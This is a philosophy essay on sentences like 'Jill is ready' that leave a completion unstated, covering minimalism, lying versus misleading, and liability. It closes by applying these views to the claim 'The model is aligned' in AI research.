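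Unsettled completions cast doubt on the view, assumed by many philosophers, that people assert propositions and that a hearer understands an assertion only if she recognises which proposition was asserted. Buchanan (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, discusses two students, Chet and Tim, who are preparing for a party. Chet says, "Every beer is in the bucket." By "every beer" he could mean all the beer they bought at the bodega or all the beer they will serve, and by "the bucket" he could mean the one in the backyard or the one filled with ice. The resulting claims can differ in truth value, and Chet can't reasonably expect Tim to settle on exactly one. Tim doesn't need to, because he understands well enough where to find a beer.

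The driver is in Tim's position. If he asked the flatmate whether she meant "ready for the journey", she would say yes, and she would also say yes to "ready to leave". Buchanan takes this willingness to accept any of several completions as evidence that none of them was exactly what the speaker intended.

MacFarlane agrees that there may be no ordinary proposition for the hearer to recover, but he thinks there is still a single content. He begins with vague words. A chemist looking at a row of test tubes, from 25 mm down to 10 mm tall, tells her assistant that some of the tall ones contain hydrofluoric acid. Neither of them has decided how tall a test tube must be to count as tall. MacFarlane treats this as practical indecision about how to use a word, not ignorance of a hidden boundary. He borrows Allan Gibbard's idea of a hyperplan, a plan that settles what to do in every possible situation,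 including how to use "tall".

MacFarlane then takes the content of an assertion to be a set of pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a hyperplan. "Richard is tall" has this content:

{⟨w, h⟩ : Richard's height in w is at least the threshold for "tall" that h sets}

A speaker can use the same content for different purposes. If everyone agrees that 5'9" counts as tall but nobody knows Richard's height, she is giving information about Richard when she calls him tall. If everyone knows that he is 5'11", she is proposing to count people of that height as tall. MacFarlane thinks the treatment extends to other unsettled words. A hyperplan could settle what "ready" requires, and the flatmate and the driver could share one content without having chosen a hyperplan. This resembles his earlier repair of minimalism, but that view relied on the conversation to settle the standard, while the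 new one allows people to leave it open.

Buchanan argues that the old problem returns. The content that words alone provide leaves too much open to be what anyone means. Someone who says "I should smoke" has a plan that excludes smoking notebook paper from a pipe in freezing weather, and much else, but doesn't settle every detail. A set of pairs may fit her state of mind exactly, but countless other sets differ from it only slightly, and her hearer can't be expected to identify the right one. The flatmate's remark raises the same difficulty, because she has ruled out "ready for bed" without deciding about the swimming things, and the driver can't tell exactly where her indecision begins.

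Buchanan uses an example with "enough" to argue that the rest of the conversation can fail to narrow the content down to what the speaker asserts. At a company retreat, Tom is eating terrible chili while his colleague Tiff tells him about her diet. When someone asks whether he is all right, he says, "I've had enough." Everyone takes him to be talking about the chili, except a colleague who has secretly read Tom's diary, knows that he can't stand Tiff, and understands that he has had enough of her. The words and the shared background point to the chili, but Tom isn't asserting that he has had enough of it, because he doesn't intend to communicate anything about it. If this is right, it also counts against Gauker's view that objective relevance determines what a speaker says.

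Buchanan raises a related objection to King's rule in a review of King's book, also called *Felicitous Underspecification* (2024). Suppose there are fifteen candidate propositions and the speaker can't expect her audience to settle on any one of them. It is no easier to see why she should expect them to settle on the disjunction of all fifteen rather than the disjunction of just the first twelve. The disjunction looks like one more candidate that she didn't specifically intend. King could reply that speakers have unconsciously learned his rule and that it singles out the full disjunction, but this is an empirical claim that his book doesn't argue for.

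Buchanan suggests giving up the search for a single content. A professor who writes only that a student is punctual and has excellent penmanship implies something unfavourable, but nobody insists that he implied exactly that the student is untalented, or exactly that the department should reject him. There is a range of such messages, with no sharp boundary. Literal remarks may work the same way. A proposition might belong to the range if it fits the sentence's meaning and if a hearer who grasped only that proposition could still do what the speaker wanted, such as find the beer.

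This describes the driver's situation well, but it makes it harder to say when the flatmate is wrong. If Jill has forgotten her swimming things, some propositions in the cloud are true and others are false. Buchanan admits that he doesn't know how to reconcile the cloud with standard accounts of how assertions add to what people jointly accept. Perhaps it is unclear whether the flatmate was right, and most people would probably hesitate to say. But they wouldn't hesitate if Jill were still in the bath, because every proposition in the cloud would then be false. A theory of clouds could start from such cases.

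### Why hearers ask "for what?"

Unsettled completions are a problem for most of the minimalists' opponents. For indexicalists, the slot in the flatmate's sentence has no single value. If they insist on one, they have to conclude that she said nothing true or false, although the driver understood her. If they allow a range of values, they need something like King's rule to determine what the driver may accept. On Recanati's account, the hearer takes the most accessible interpretation, which explains how the driver might settle on the journey but not why it wouldn't matter if the flatmate had been thinking of the weekend. Even Bach, who doesn't need context to complete the sentence, holds that the speaker means a complete proposition.

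Minimalists can assign the sentence a content without a completion. Cappelen and Lepore can even welcome several candidate completions, since they think every utterance asserts many propositions. But if the flatmate asserted all three claims about Jill, she asserted something false as soon as Jill left her swimming things behind, and that verdict seems too harsh.

Their harder task is to explain why a hearer who is told only that Jill is ready asks "for what?" If the sentence already expresses a complete proposition, he should be able to understand it without asking. Borg can also give Schoubye and Stokke's explanation, that the weak content is too trivial to be useful. But this doesn't account for the difference between "Jill is ready" and "Jill is ready for something", which are equally trivial on her view. A hearer may ask "for what?" after either sentence, but, as the "I wonder for what"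 test showed, only a speaker who has used the bare sentence has to have an answer. The answer needn't be precise. The driver would be satisfied if the flatmate replied either "for the trip" or "to go".

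## What thin propositions explain about lying and liability

Even if "Jill is ready" expresses the thin proposition that Jill is ready for something, that proposition may be useless, because speakers almost never mean it and hearers almost never take them to mean it. Borg (2017), in *Explanatory roles for minimal content*, quotes two critics who press this objection. Robyn Carston asks why anyone should expect the meaning of a sentence to be true or false, when people treat sentences as reusable tools and nearly always add something to them. Stephen Levinson objects that when a minimalist's theory gives the wrong verdict on an utterance, the minimalist can say that the hearer's later inferences correct it, but the defender of any bad theory could say the same.

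In *Pursuing Meaning*, Borg conceded that a semantic theory shouldn't try to match people's judgements about what a speaker said. She now thinks that she conceded too much and that some of those judgements do track thin propositions, especially when people want to hold a speaker to their exact words.

### Two kinds of liability

Borg argues that "what is said" has several meanings. It can mean whatever people would accept in a report beginning "She said that", or whatever the speaker adds to the participants' shared information. Both can include implicatures. If someone invites Beth to a rehearsal and she answers "I've got a meeting", people can fairly report that she said she couldn't come, and everyone will plan on her absence.

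The other notions concern responsibility. Strict linguistic liability covers the literal content of a speaker's sentence, and is all or nothing. Conversational liability covers the other things she conveys, and comes in degrees. Borg (2024), in *What Is It to Be Responsible for What You Say?*, illustrates the difference with "The train leaves at 11am". When a woman tells a friend this to explain why she can't have lunch with him, he has no complaint if the train actually leaves at 10:56. But a passenger who hears it from the rail enquiry line and reaches the platform at 10:57 has good reason to feel aggrieved.

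The passenger is certainly strict about the time, but not in every way. The sentence doesn't mention the train's destination, yet she would be just as aggrieved to learn that the 11 o'clock was going somewhere else. Borg can reply that "the train" refers to the one the passenger asked about, since minimalists let context fix reference. But "Jill is ready" contains no phrase that refers to the exam, so with "ready" it matters whether people are strict about the thin proposition or the completed one.

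Borg also argues that contextualists need the notion of liability, because neither grammar nor psychology can establish their distinction between explicatures and implicatures. An explicature is the completed or enriched proposition that a speaker explicitly communicates. One grammatical test assigns material to the explicature if it can fall within the scope of "not" or "if". But sarcastic meanings also pass this test. For example, someone who says "If you have one more brilliant idea like that, you'll be fired" is talking about bad ideas, and few theorists want to count that as explicit content.

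Suppose a man invites a woman to dinner and she replies, "Umm, oh look, there's a three-legged dog over there." He may recognise a refusal at once, from a general rule about irrelevant replies to invitations. If so, his mental process needn't include working out the explicature, an enriched proposition about the dog.

Borg recommends looking at degrees of conversational liability instead. If a speaker says that Jones blew the whistle on bad practices at work and was sacked, she is more responsible for the suggestion that Jones was sacked as a result than for the suggestion that he has a strong legal case. The first can therefore count as explicature and the second as implicature. A contextualist who takes this advice can't consistently dismiss judgements of liability that follow literal content. But she might still ask why strict liability is a separate kind of responsibility and not just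 the highest degree of conversational liability.

### Lying and misleading

Borg's main evidence for a separate kind comes from lying. She classifies speech acts by whether the speaker believes the sentence's literal content and by what the speaker intends to convey. In this table, *p* is the literal content and *p\** is some other proposition.

| | Intends to convey *p* | Intends to convey *p\**, believing it true | Intends to convey *p\**, believing it false |
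|---|---|---|---|
| **Believes *p* is true** | literal communication | non-literal communication that makes *p* more precise, and some metaphor | misleading |
| **Believes *p* is false** | lying | loose talk, hyperbole, irony, sarcasm | deception |

Most ordinary talk belongs in the middle column. "It's two o'clock" is usually false if taken to the second, and nobody minds. Borg admits that people use "misleading" and "deception" more loosely than they are used in the table. In her sense, it is deception to tell a man "SOMEONE hasn't paid you back yet", with heavy stress on "someone", to make him think that Jones owes him money when everyone has repaid him.

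The example that best separates lying from misleading comes from Jennifer Saul's book on the subject. A rich fundamentalist will leave her fortune to Jack if he has lived by Christian teaching. The speaker wants Jack to get the money but knows that his children came before the wedding. She says:

Jack got married and had two children.

The fundamentalist will conclude that the wedding came first, as the speaker intends. If someone later confronts the speaker, she can protest that she never said so. Her conduct may be as bad as lying, but most people would say that she misled the woman and didn't lie to her. This verdict makes sense if the literal content leaves the order open. The speaker believes that content and knows that what she conveys is false, which is the table's pattern for misleading. (Jörg Meibauer and Paul Faulkner disagree, and count cases like this as lies.)

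Contextualists can answer that explicatures depend on the situation, and that in this one the explicature leaves out the order. Borg finds this hard to reconcile with relevance theory, because the order is what the fundamentalist wants to know and so should be the first thing she adds. Borg also points out that we can ask whether the speaker of almost any utterance would have lied or only misled. People can apparently answer by setting the enrichment aside, even when it is obviously what the speaker communicated.

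This is good evidence that people can separate literal content from what a speaker adds to it, but it isn't yet evidence for thin propositions about readiness, because Bach also holds that "Jack got married and had two children" expresses a complete proposition, which the speaker then expands with "in that order". One reviewer of an earlier version of Borg's paper raised a similar worry, that all her example sentences plausibly express a proposition anyway.

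### Clinton's present tense

One of Saul's examples does involve a missing part. When an interviewer asked President Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, he replied, "There is no improper relation." People thought he was denying that there was or ever had been one. There had been one, but it was presumably over. Saul regards this as a classic case of misleading without lying, because what Clinton said about himself and Lewinsky was true when he said it.

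To get this result, Saul has to count "between Lewinsky and me" as part of what Clinton said and leave out "or ever has been". Her principle is that context contributes to what is said only if the sentence would otherwise have no content that is true or false. This is the same line that Bach draws between completion and expansion. Borg's thin proposition, by contrast, is that there are no improper relations between anybody. That is trivially false, so it can't be the true thing that Clinton was careful to say.

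Borg first replies that Clinton's answer may be elliptical, since the interviewer's question had just mentioned both him and the intern. The literal content would then include them. Her second reply grants that the literal content is the trivial falsehood, but says that Clinton still didn't lie, because he didn't intend to convey it. He used a literally false sentence to convey a different falsehood, which makes his remark deception. Someone who had no such relationship could have said the same words as harmless loose talk.

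The second reply reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. If Clinton had said "There *was* no improper relation," he would have been lying. But the thin proposition of that sentence, that nobody had ever had an improper relation, is also trivially false, and he wouldn't have intended to convey it either.

| Clinton's words | Thin proposition | With "between Lewinsky and me" | Borg's table | Ordinary verdict |
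|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no improper relation" | false | true | deception | misleading |
| "There was no improper relation" | false | false | deception | lying |

Clinton chose the word "is" carefully, but the choice makes a difference only once the completion is in place. Borg allows in a note that people sometimes lie with enriched content. For example, someone who is asked "Have you eaten yet?" and answers "I've had breakfast" is arguably lying if they haven't had breakfast that day. She thinks such cases are more controversial than lies with literal content. The past-tense denial doesn't seem controversial, though, and if its completed content is what makes it a lie, the thin proposition plays no part in the explanation. Her appeal to ellipsis is more promising because it makes the completion part of the literal content, but ellipsis requires earlier words to copy.

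### "I just said I was ready for something"

Speakers often say "Jill is ready" when no earlier words specify what she is ready for. Jill's parents come to see her tutor just before the exam, and he tells them "Jill is ready," knowing that she hasn't opened a book. But she is ready for a party on Saturday, so Borg's thin proposition is true. Borg therefore classes the remark as misleading in her table, though it sounds like a lie.

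Now suppose Jill is fully prepared and the tutor, hoping to sell more lessons, says "Jill isn't ready." If "ready" means "ready for something", he has literally said that she is ready for nothing, a result that Seymour (2010), in *Speech act pluralism, minimal content and pragmemes*, considers absurd in most if not all contexts. The tutor believes this literal content is false but doesn't intend to convey it, so his remark counts as deception rather than lying. The opposite false claim about the exam isn't a lie either, but it counts as misleading.

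Cappelen and Lepore's version of the thin proposition doesn't fit in the table. The tutor has views about whether Jill is ready for the exam and for the party, but presumably none about whether she is just ready, so he neither believes nor disbelieves the literal content. Indexicalists avoid this problem because they hold that the tutor believes what his sentence expresses is false. On Bach's view, the sentence expresses no proposition for him to disbelieve, but Bach can still say that the tutor lies if he asserts a completed proposition he believes to be false.

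Borg offers a small piece of evidence for her view. A child says "I'm ready", turns out not to be ready for school, and tries to avoid trouble by saying he only claimed to be ready for something. Borg thinks children like to exploit thin contents in this way. The excuse is intelligible, but it is a joke, and it would hardly persuade a parent that the child had misled her rather than lied. The woman who talked about Jack, by contrast, has a real point when she says she never mentioned the order.

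A guilty speaker has a better excuse, which is to claim a different completion. The tutor can say that he was talking about the party. *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability* describes this as a general problem with context-sensitive language. Because hearers rely heavily on context, a speaker can assert something and later deny responsibility for it by claiming that the hearers misread the situation. Jill's parents may not believe the tutor, and they can blame him for not adding the two or three words that would have made him clear, but if he did mean the party, he didn't lie. Claiming to have said something complete, but different from what the parents heard, looks like a defence against the charge of lying, whereas the first excuse, that he said only something thin, does not.

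Seymour, who is sympathetic to minimalism, would include the completion in the literal content. He thinks "A is ready" implicitly contains a demonstrative and amounts to "A is ready for this", because the sentence is obviously incomplete and yet figures in valid arguments. For example, "All those who are ready won't be surprised" and "A is ready" entail that A won't be surprised, just as they would if both contained "for this". On this view, the tutor is strictly liable for a claim about the exam. The view requires a longer list of context-sensitive expressions, which Seymour is willing to accept but Cappelen and Lepore are not.

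### Using a firearm

Courts also hold people to literal content, and Borg uses a US Supreme Court case to show that this includes content contextualists might call incomplete. A federal statute added five years to the sentence of anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the defendant had tried to trade a gun for drugs. He argued that "uses a firearm" covered only using it as a weapon.

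The Court ruled against him. It reasoned that Congress could have said so if it had wanted to cover only use as a weapon, and that the most familiar way of using a firearm isn't the only way. The majority accepted that scratching one's head with a gun might count as using it, but added that this would carry no penalty because it wouldn't further the crime. They also thought the dissenters' narrower reading would let off a criminal who hit his victim with a pistol.

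Borg finds the Court's decision reasonable, though she doesn't claim that the Court had to decide as it did. She argues that we can't make sense of the majority's reasoning unless the statute has a content without the addition "as a weapon". That seems right. This content also has the form she proposes for "ready", since using a firearm means using it in some way or other.

But "use" is a poor substitute for "ready". "He used a gun, I wonder what for" is acceptable, so by the "I wonder" test "use" belongs with "eat", not "ready". Bach could agree that "He used a firearm" expresses a proposition. Borg suggests that a contextualist would find "use" incomplete because Recanati says something similar about "cut", but his claim belongs to the more radical view that even ordinary verbs need background assumptions before they apply to anything. Borg also agrees with one of her reviewers that "ready"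 and "enough" rarely if ever occur in legislation without further definition. Legislators presumably add the definition because nobody could enforce a law requiring people to be ready for something or other.

Perjury at first seems to fit Borg's account better. She reports that in every example of perjury she has examined, the charge rested on literal content and not on an enrichment. She notes one complication, the 1987 California case *People v. Meza*, in which a judge asked a group of potential jurors whether any of them knew the defendant, and one who did kept quiet. The courts treated his silence as perjury. Because he hadn't uttered a sentence, he had expressed no literal content he could be liable for, and the content came entirely from the judge's question.

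### Commitment and deniability in experiments

If people are strictly liable only for literal content, they should find it harder to deny than anything they add to it. Sternau, Ariel and colleagues (2015), in *Levels of interpretation*, tested this with Hebrew-speaking students at Tel Aviv University. They wrote 24 short scenes, each in four versions. In one, a student asks to see her professor, who agrees but adds one of these remarks:

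- "The meeting will be short" (literal meaning).
- "It's going to be short" (explicature).
- "I don't have much time now" (strong implicature).
- "I wish we could have sat down for a long meeting" (weak implicature).

In the first experiment, 72 participants read such scenes and judged whether it was true that, according to the professor, the meeting would be short. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. In the second, another 48 people rated from 1 to 7 how far the speaker could deny having said this.

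| Level of meaning | Judged true | Confidence | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|
| literal meaning | 94% | 6.36 | 1.83 |
| explicature | 94% | 6.46 | 2.04 |
| strong implicature | 80% | 6.12 | 3.21 |
| weak implicature | 60% | 5.80 | 4.39 |

The first experiment found no difference in how hard literal meanings and explicatures were to deny, and Sternau and colleagues concluded that it did not support the view that bare literal meaning is psychologically real. They read the second experiment as support for minimalists, but the difference there is only 0.21 on a seven-point scale. The difference was significant across scenes but fell just short of significance across participants (p = 0.08). Explicatures and literal meanings were both far harder to deny than implicatures.

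Borg suggests that the choice of examples hid a larger difference in the first experiment. Half of the explicatures added only a pronoun's reference or the missing words of a sentence fragment, and some minimalists count both as semantic content. The professor's "it", for instance, refers to the meeting. This explanation is fair, but it also means much of the study didn't test the additions minimalists and contextualists disagree about. In a preliminary follow-up, Sternau and colleagues found that references and completed fragments were harder to deny than enrichments such as reading "and" as "and then".

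Later experiments on deception compared completion with expansion directly. Participants held speakers more accountable for a falsehood they communicated explicitly than for one they merely implied, whether or not the explicit content included some enrichment. They also held speakers more accountable when hearers had to complete the sentence to reach the falsehood than when hearers had to expand it. Saul's principle predicts this difference. Borg can describe it as a difference in degree of conversational liability, but it suggests that the tutor's false claim about the exam is closer to a lie than the false suggestion about Jack's wedding is.

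Borg also cites research on children as evidence that people hear unenriched contents. All the adults in one Hebrew study rejected "Big Bird is wearing a scarf or a hat" when he was wearing both, but even nine-year-olds were almost as likely to accept it as to reject it. Like the example of Jack, this shows that a literal content is available for sentences with words such as "or", "some" and "and". It isn't evidence of how children understand "ready" when nobody has said for what.

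In her 2024 paper, Borg discusses Paul Chambers, who tweeted that he would blow an English airport "sky high" if it didn't reopen in time for his flight. Airport staff didn't follow their procedure for terrorist threats, so they weren't holding him to his literal words, but they did tell the police. Two courts found the tweet menacing before the High Court cleared him. Borg thinks the airport and the courts all set strict liability aside and disagreed about his conversational liability. She says the conditions under which each kind applies are complex and hard to state, and refers to her joint work on them with Patrick Connolly.

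Buchanan and Schiller, in *Meaning and Responsibility*, argue that an assertion sometimes makes us responsible for more than the literal meaning of our words and sometimes for less. They want to explain this with a general account of people's responsibility for their actions. If they are right, we can't infer what a sentence means directly from a judgement about what its speaker is responsible for.

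### What makes a thin content the right one?

In 2007 Lenny Clapp raised a more basic objection, which is that there are no grounds for selecting one minimal semantic theory as correct. Borg discusses it in *Semantics and the place of psychological evidence*. For example, one theory assigns "Jill is ready" the content that she is ready for something, another that she is just ready, and a third could say that she is ready for everything. With a suitable account of how hearers get from the literal content to "ready for the exam", all three theories agree on what speakers communicate. Levinson asked what evidence could count against such a theory, whereas Clapp asks what natural fact about speakers could make one of the theories true and the others false.

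Borg says that minimalists can answer him. If the mind contains a module for language, as she argued in 2004, the correct content might simply be what that module produces. However, experiments so far have neither supported nor refuted the idea that people process meaning in a sealed-off module. A minimalist could also appeal to norms and hold that a word's meaning depends on which uses speakers would accept as correct, not on what they usually convey with it.

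Liability is a norm of this kind, and it provides a good answer to Clapp in the case of "and". People do not count the woman who spoke about Jack as having lied, which supports a content that leaves out the order of events. A similar answer for "ready" would require people to accept "I only said she was ready for something" as a defence against a charge of lying. If Jill's parents would accept it, that would be a fact about speakers that supports Borg's content over Cappelen and Lepore's. If they would accept only "I meant the party", they are holding the tutor to a completed claim, and their practice gives Clapp no reason to believe that the bare sentence has a thin content.

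## What each account says of 'the model is aligned'

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often call a system "aligned", meaning roughly that it does what people intend or acts in keeping with their values. Like "Jill is ready", the sentence "The model is aligned" is grammatical, but a hearer can still ask "aligned with whom?", just as Jill's parents could have asked the tutor "ready for what?" "Ready" is an everyday word, but researchers have proposed definitions of "aligned". If one of these has caught on, the hearer's question may already have an answer.

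### What writers add to "aligned"

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński point out in *Position* (2026) that alignment is a relation between two things. Anyone who talks about AI alignment therefore has to say what is aligned and what it is aligned with. The paper describes three conceptions in the research literature that differ on both.

| Conception | What is aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | behaviour that developers can measure directly | the developer's intentions |
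| Social Judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | an outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover Avoidance | the goals of very capable future systems | goals that don't involve taking control from humans |

A system that recommends videos may get as many clicks as possible, as its designers wanted, and also get its users addicted. It is then aligned on the first conception and misaligned on the second. Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one conception can be a setback on another. A language model that makes up fewer facts spreads less misinformation, but it also becomes more competent, which researchers who fear an AI takeover may not want without extra precautions.

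Which conception of "aligned" a speaker has in mind also affects what the sentence is about. Whatever the tutor meant by "ready", he was talking about Jill. But someone with the social conception in mind is talking about the software together with the people who use it and the purposes they use it for.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, asks "aligned to what?" and argues that human intentions and values don't pick out one fixed target, because they vary, conflict and change. He lists five candidates, taken from Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. He also separates two uses of "misaligned", which can describe a system that departs from a target somebody has specified or a system that causes harm. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It might well have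 counted as aligned relative to what people wanted and knew at the time. If Transformers later did terrible damage, someone who judged by consequences could call the same system misaligned. Großmann thinks the target must be set beforehand, because otherwise critics can describe almost any bad result as unintended.

Other additions concern the respects in which a model is aligned. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) separate knowledge, skills and behaviours. They also ask how widely the alignment applies. A model might avoid stealing everywhere, but ask for a manager's approval before booking flights only at a company with that rule. They also ask whether the alignment is for one person, a small group, a community or everybody. They find that most research concerns general behaviours meant to suit everybody.

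*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) defines alignment with human values as being helpful, honest and harmless. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) distinguishes two standards for avoiding power-seeking that nobody intended. A system meets the stricter standard if it wouldn't seek power in this way on any physically possible input, and the looser one if it doesn't do so on any input it will actually receive.

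So writers add a target, a list of respects and a range of inputs, but it doesn't follow that "The model is aligned" has three gaps. "Aligned" goes with "with" much as "ready" goes with "for", but respects and conditions can be added to almost any adjective. For example, someone can be honest about money, or honest when sober. Leaving out respects and conditions seems more like saying that John went to the gym without saying what he did there.

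Under Jha and colleagues' Task Reliability definition, a system is misaligned if its outputs fall short of the most competent ones "in at least one respect". "Aligned" would then resemble "healthy", since one serious illness is enough to stop a person being healthy. Every respect would count, so context would not need to settle which ones matter. But then hardly any real system would be aligned, and people who call a model aligned presumably have only some respects in mind.

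### Like "ready", like "hungry", or "aligned with something"

"Aligned" could work in at least three ways when the sentence doesn't name a target. Like "ready", it may need a completion that the hearer can identify. It may be a technical term whose definition supplies the target, just as "hungry" means hungry for food unless somebody adds something else. Or the sentence may mean that the model is aligned with something or other, which is how Borg would treat it if she extended her account of "ready".

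The comparison with "hungry" is plausible. A mechanic who says that the wheels are aligned doesn't expect to be asked "with what?", because the word has a settled use in a garage. The reading "aligned with something" also has some precedent. During the Cold War, a non-aligned country was one that had joined neither bloc, so "aligned" there meant aligned with one bloc or the other.

There seem to be no published experiments on how people understand "aligned". The test sentences below are invented, and the verdicts on them are informal judgements that other speakers may not share.

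"Aligned with something" is a poor reading of "aligned". Suppose thieves steal a model and retrain it to serve their aims. The model is now aligned with something, but nobody would conclude that it is aligned, just as nobody concludes that Tipper is ready because he is ready for a nap. Someone who said "The model is aligned, I wonder with whom" would also sound confused, so by Fillmore's test the speaker should be able to identify the omitted target. The test doesn't show whether "aligned" is more like "ready" or "hungry", though, because a researcher who relies on a definition can also identify the target.

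Bach asked whether a speaker could mean just that the model is aligned and nothing more. A salesman who says that his model is aligned, and explains that he means with nobody in particular, doesn't seem to know what he is claiming. A researcher who worries about takeovers might say "No, it's just aligned", and her colleagues would understand that the model isn't secretly working against people. This doesn't show that there is a property of being just plain aligned, because her colleagues already share a target that she needn't mention.

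The sentence also has a reading that needs no target. "Aligned" is the past participle of a verb, and Varshney and colleagues note that developers now use "alignment" to name a stage in building a language model, after the initial training on large amounts of data. "The model is aligned" can therefore mean that the model has been through that stage. A speaker who means this can add without contradiction that the model still does a poor job for its users.

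Where no definition is in force, "aligned" behaves more like "ready". Compare these sentences:

- Jill is ready, but not for the exam.
- Art is hungry, but not for food.
- The model is aligned, but not with its users.

The remark about Art sounds like the start of a metaphor, while the remark about the model sounds like an ordinary complaint. The complaint would be a contradiction if "aligned" meant "aligned with users' interests" by definition.

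Binding gives similar evidence. "Each firm's model is aligned" can mean that each model follows its own firm's instructions. This is weak evidence for a slot, because a definition that mentioned "its developer" would produce the same reading. A better example keeps the model the same and varies the target. A bank and a hospital buy the same model on the same day, and it follows the bank's rules but breaks the hospital's. Someone who has been discussing each customer's rules says:

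Only one customer got an aligned model.

This can be true, and the customer is the bank. If "aligned" meant aligned with something, both customers got an aligned model. If it meant aligned with every customer's rules, neither did. The sentence is true only if the target changes from the bank's rules to the hospital's as "only one customer" ranges over the two buyers. A definition could allow this by making the target the rules of whoever is using the model, but then the conversation has to supply a user, and the word needs a completion after all. (The reading does take some setting up. Without the talk about rules, many people would probably be puzzled that the same model could be aligned for one buyer and not for the other.)

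In the collection test, a developer says "Our model is aligned", meaning aligned with the company's instructions, and an official says the same of another model, meaning aligned with national law. "Both models are aligned" is an acceptable summary from someone who has seen only the two quoted remarks, but a poor one from someone who knows what each speaker meant. So far, this matches the nurse's joke about surgery and lunch.

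Without "both", "The two models are aligned" can mean that they are aligned with each other, whereas "Jill and Bill are ready" can't mean that they are ready for each other. "Parallel" and "similar" work the same way as "aligned", and both express relations, so this is good evidence that "aligned" has a second argument place. "The two models are aligned" can also mean that they are aligned as a group, which doesn't follow from each model being aligned. Großmann argues that individually aligned AI systems can still form a harmful collective.

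On this evidence, "aligned" is best described by a mixed account. It has a few technical senses, and a small group that shares one of them can use the bare sentence without confusion. Jha and colleagues call "AI alignment" polysemous, meaning it has several related senses. Listing separate senses was hopeless for "ready" but is manageable here, as it was for "safe". However, choosing a sense doesn't always settle the target. In the Task Reliability sense, the target is the developer's intentions, but if one company builds a product on another company's model, there are two developers. Outside a group with a shared definition, hearers have to work out the target, much as Nina's hearers had to work out the rain.

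### One model, two conversations

The differences between theories of bare sentences about "aligned" are easier to see when everything about a model is settled except what the word requires. In an invented example, testers have run a model on 100 tasks of each kind, the pass mark is 95, and everyone accepts the tests.

| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the developer's instructions | 98 | 96 |
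| Served the users' interests | 97 | 80 |

Priya works for the developer and knows all four scores. An engineer asks her whether the model follows the developer's instructions, and she replies, "The model is aligned." Later a customer who wants the model for an unfamiliar kind of work asks whether it will serve her staff's interests, and Priya gives the same reply.

| Account | Is the sentence true? | What Priya asserts | What she is liable for |
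|---|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and Lepore | it has the same truth value both times, but the scores don't show which | that the model is aligned, along with a true claim to the engineer and a false one to the customer | everything she asserts, including the false claim |
| Borg | true both times | what she communicates, which is true to the engineer and false to the customer | strictly, only the thin truth; conversationally, the false claim too |
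| Bach | neither true nor false | a completed claim, true to the engineer and false to the customer | the completed claim |
| Indexicalism | true to the engineer, false to the customer | what the sentence expresses each time | what the sentence expresses, as its literal content |
| Free enrichment | what she says is true to the engineer and false to the customer | the completed and enriched claim | the completed and enriched claim |
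| Occasion-sensitivity | true to the engineer, false to the customer | what reasonable judges would take her to be saying | that claim, as they would understand it |

Only Borg has a worked-out theory of strict liability. The other entries in the last column are extrapolations from what each view implies about assertion, so they are less certain than the rest of the table.

All six accounts are consistent with the customer having a false belief and Priya being to blame for it. They differ on what her sentence contributed. According to Cappelen and Lepore, it expresses a single proposition with a single truth value. But the four scores fully describe how the model did on the tests, so asking whether it is aligned, full stop, is as odd as MacFarlane's question about the ant.

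On Borg's account, "The model is aligned" is true, because the model is aligned with the developer's instructions and therefore with something. Priya has then misled the customer without lying to her. Most people would probably call it a lie, since Priya knew about the 80 and gave a direct answer to a direct question. The account does worse if Priya is honest and tells the customer "The model isn't aligned." With wide scope for "not", this is literally false, as "Steel is not strong enough" was. Fisher's weaker content doesn't settle whether either of Priya's sentences is true.

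Bach and the indexicalist attribute the same completed claims to Priya. The customer would have no reason to care whether "with the users' interests" was part of the sentence's content or only part of what Priya meant. The difference would matter to a lawyer who wanted to hold Priya to the literal content of her words, because on Bach's view that content can't be true or false.

Indexicalism and free enrichment differ in a way the table doesn't show. Suppose Priya tells another customer, who will use the model only for familiar tasks, "The model is aligned with its users' interests." The sentence now has its "with" phrase, and Priya seems to have told the truth, since the score was 97. But no word in the sentence limits the claim to familiar tasks. Recanati can let the hearer add the limit freely. An indexicalist has to find another slot, for tasks or inputs, or accept that the sentence covers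 unfamiliar tasks too and is false. A slot for inputs is not absurd, given how often writers specify them, but "on familiar tasks" can also go with "honest" and "fast", and the indexicalist hoped to avoid putting a slot in every such word. Bach could say that Priya's sentence expresses a complete proposition and that she means a narrower one, like the mother who told her son that he wasn't going to die.

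Travis would say that the stipulation already assumes an answer to what serves a user's interests, since a tester has to decide this to award a point. If a man asks for help placing a bet at three in the morning and the model refuses, one tester might award the point because gambling is bad for him, and another might withhold it because he is an adult who asked for help. "Aligned with its users' interests" can be understood either way, and the score of 97 seems definite only because the testers have settled on one understanding.

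A published definition would change the verdicts. If the developer had defined "aligned" as following the developer's instructions, Priya's sentence would be true both times. If the definition required the model to serve users' interests on all kinds of task, the sentence would be false both times, even when said to the engineer, who was asking about something else. If someone adapted Carlsmith's looser standard to users' interests, the sentence's truth would depend on how people used the model. It could be true while everybody used the model for familiar work, and false once the customer with the unfamiliar work bought it.

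This is the best case for minimalism about "aligned". Minimalists struggled to say what being "just ready" involves, but with a definition they could say what being aligned involves without relying on the conversation. Priya would then be strictly liable for a definite claim. But the customer may never have seen the definition. She asked about her staff, and if the definition concerns only the developer's instructions, Priya's claim would be true but wouldn't answer the customer's question.

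### A mixed result for three audiences

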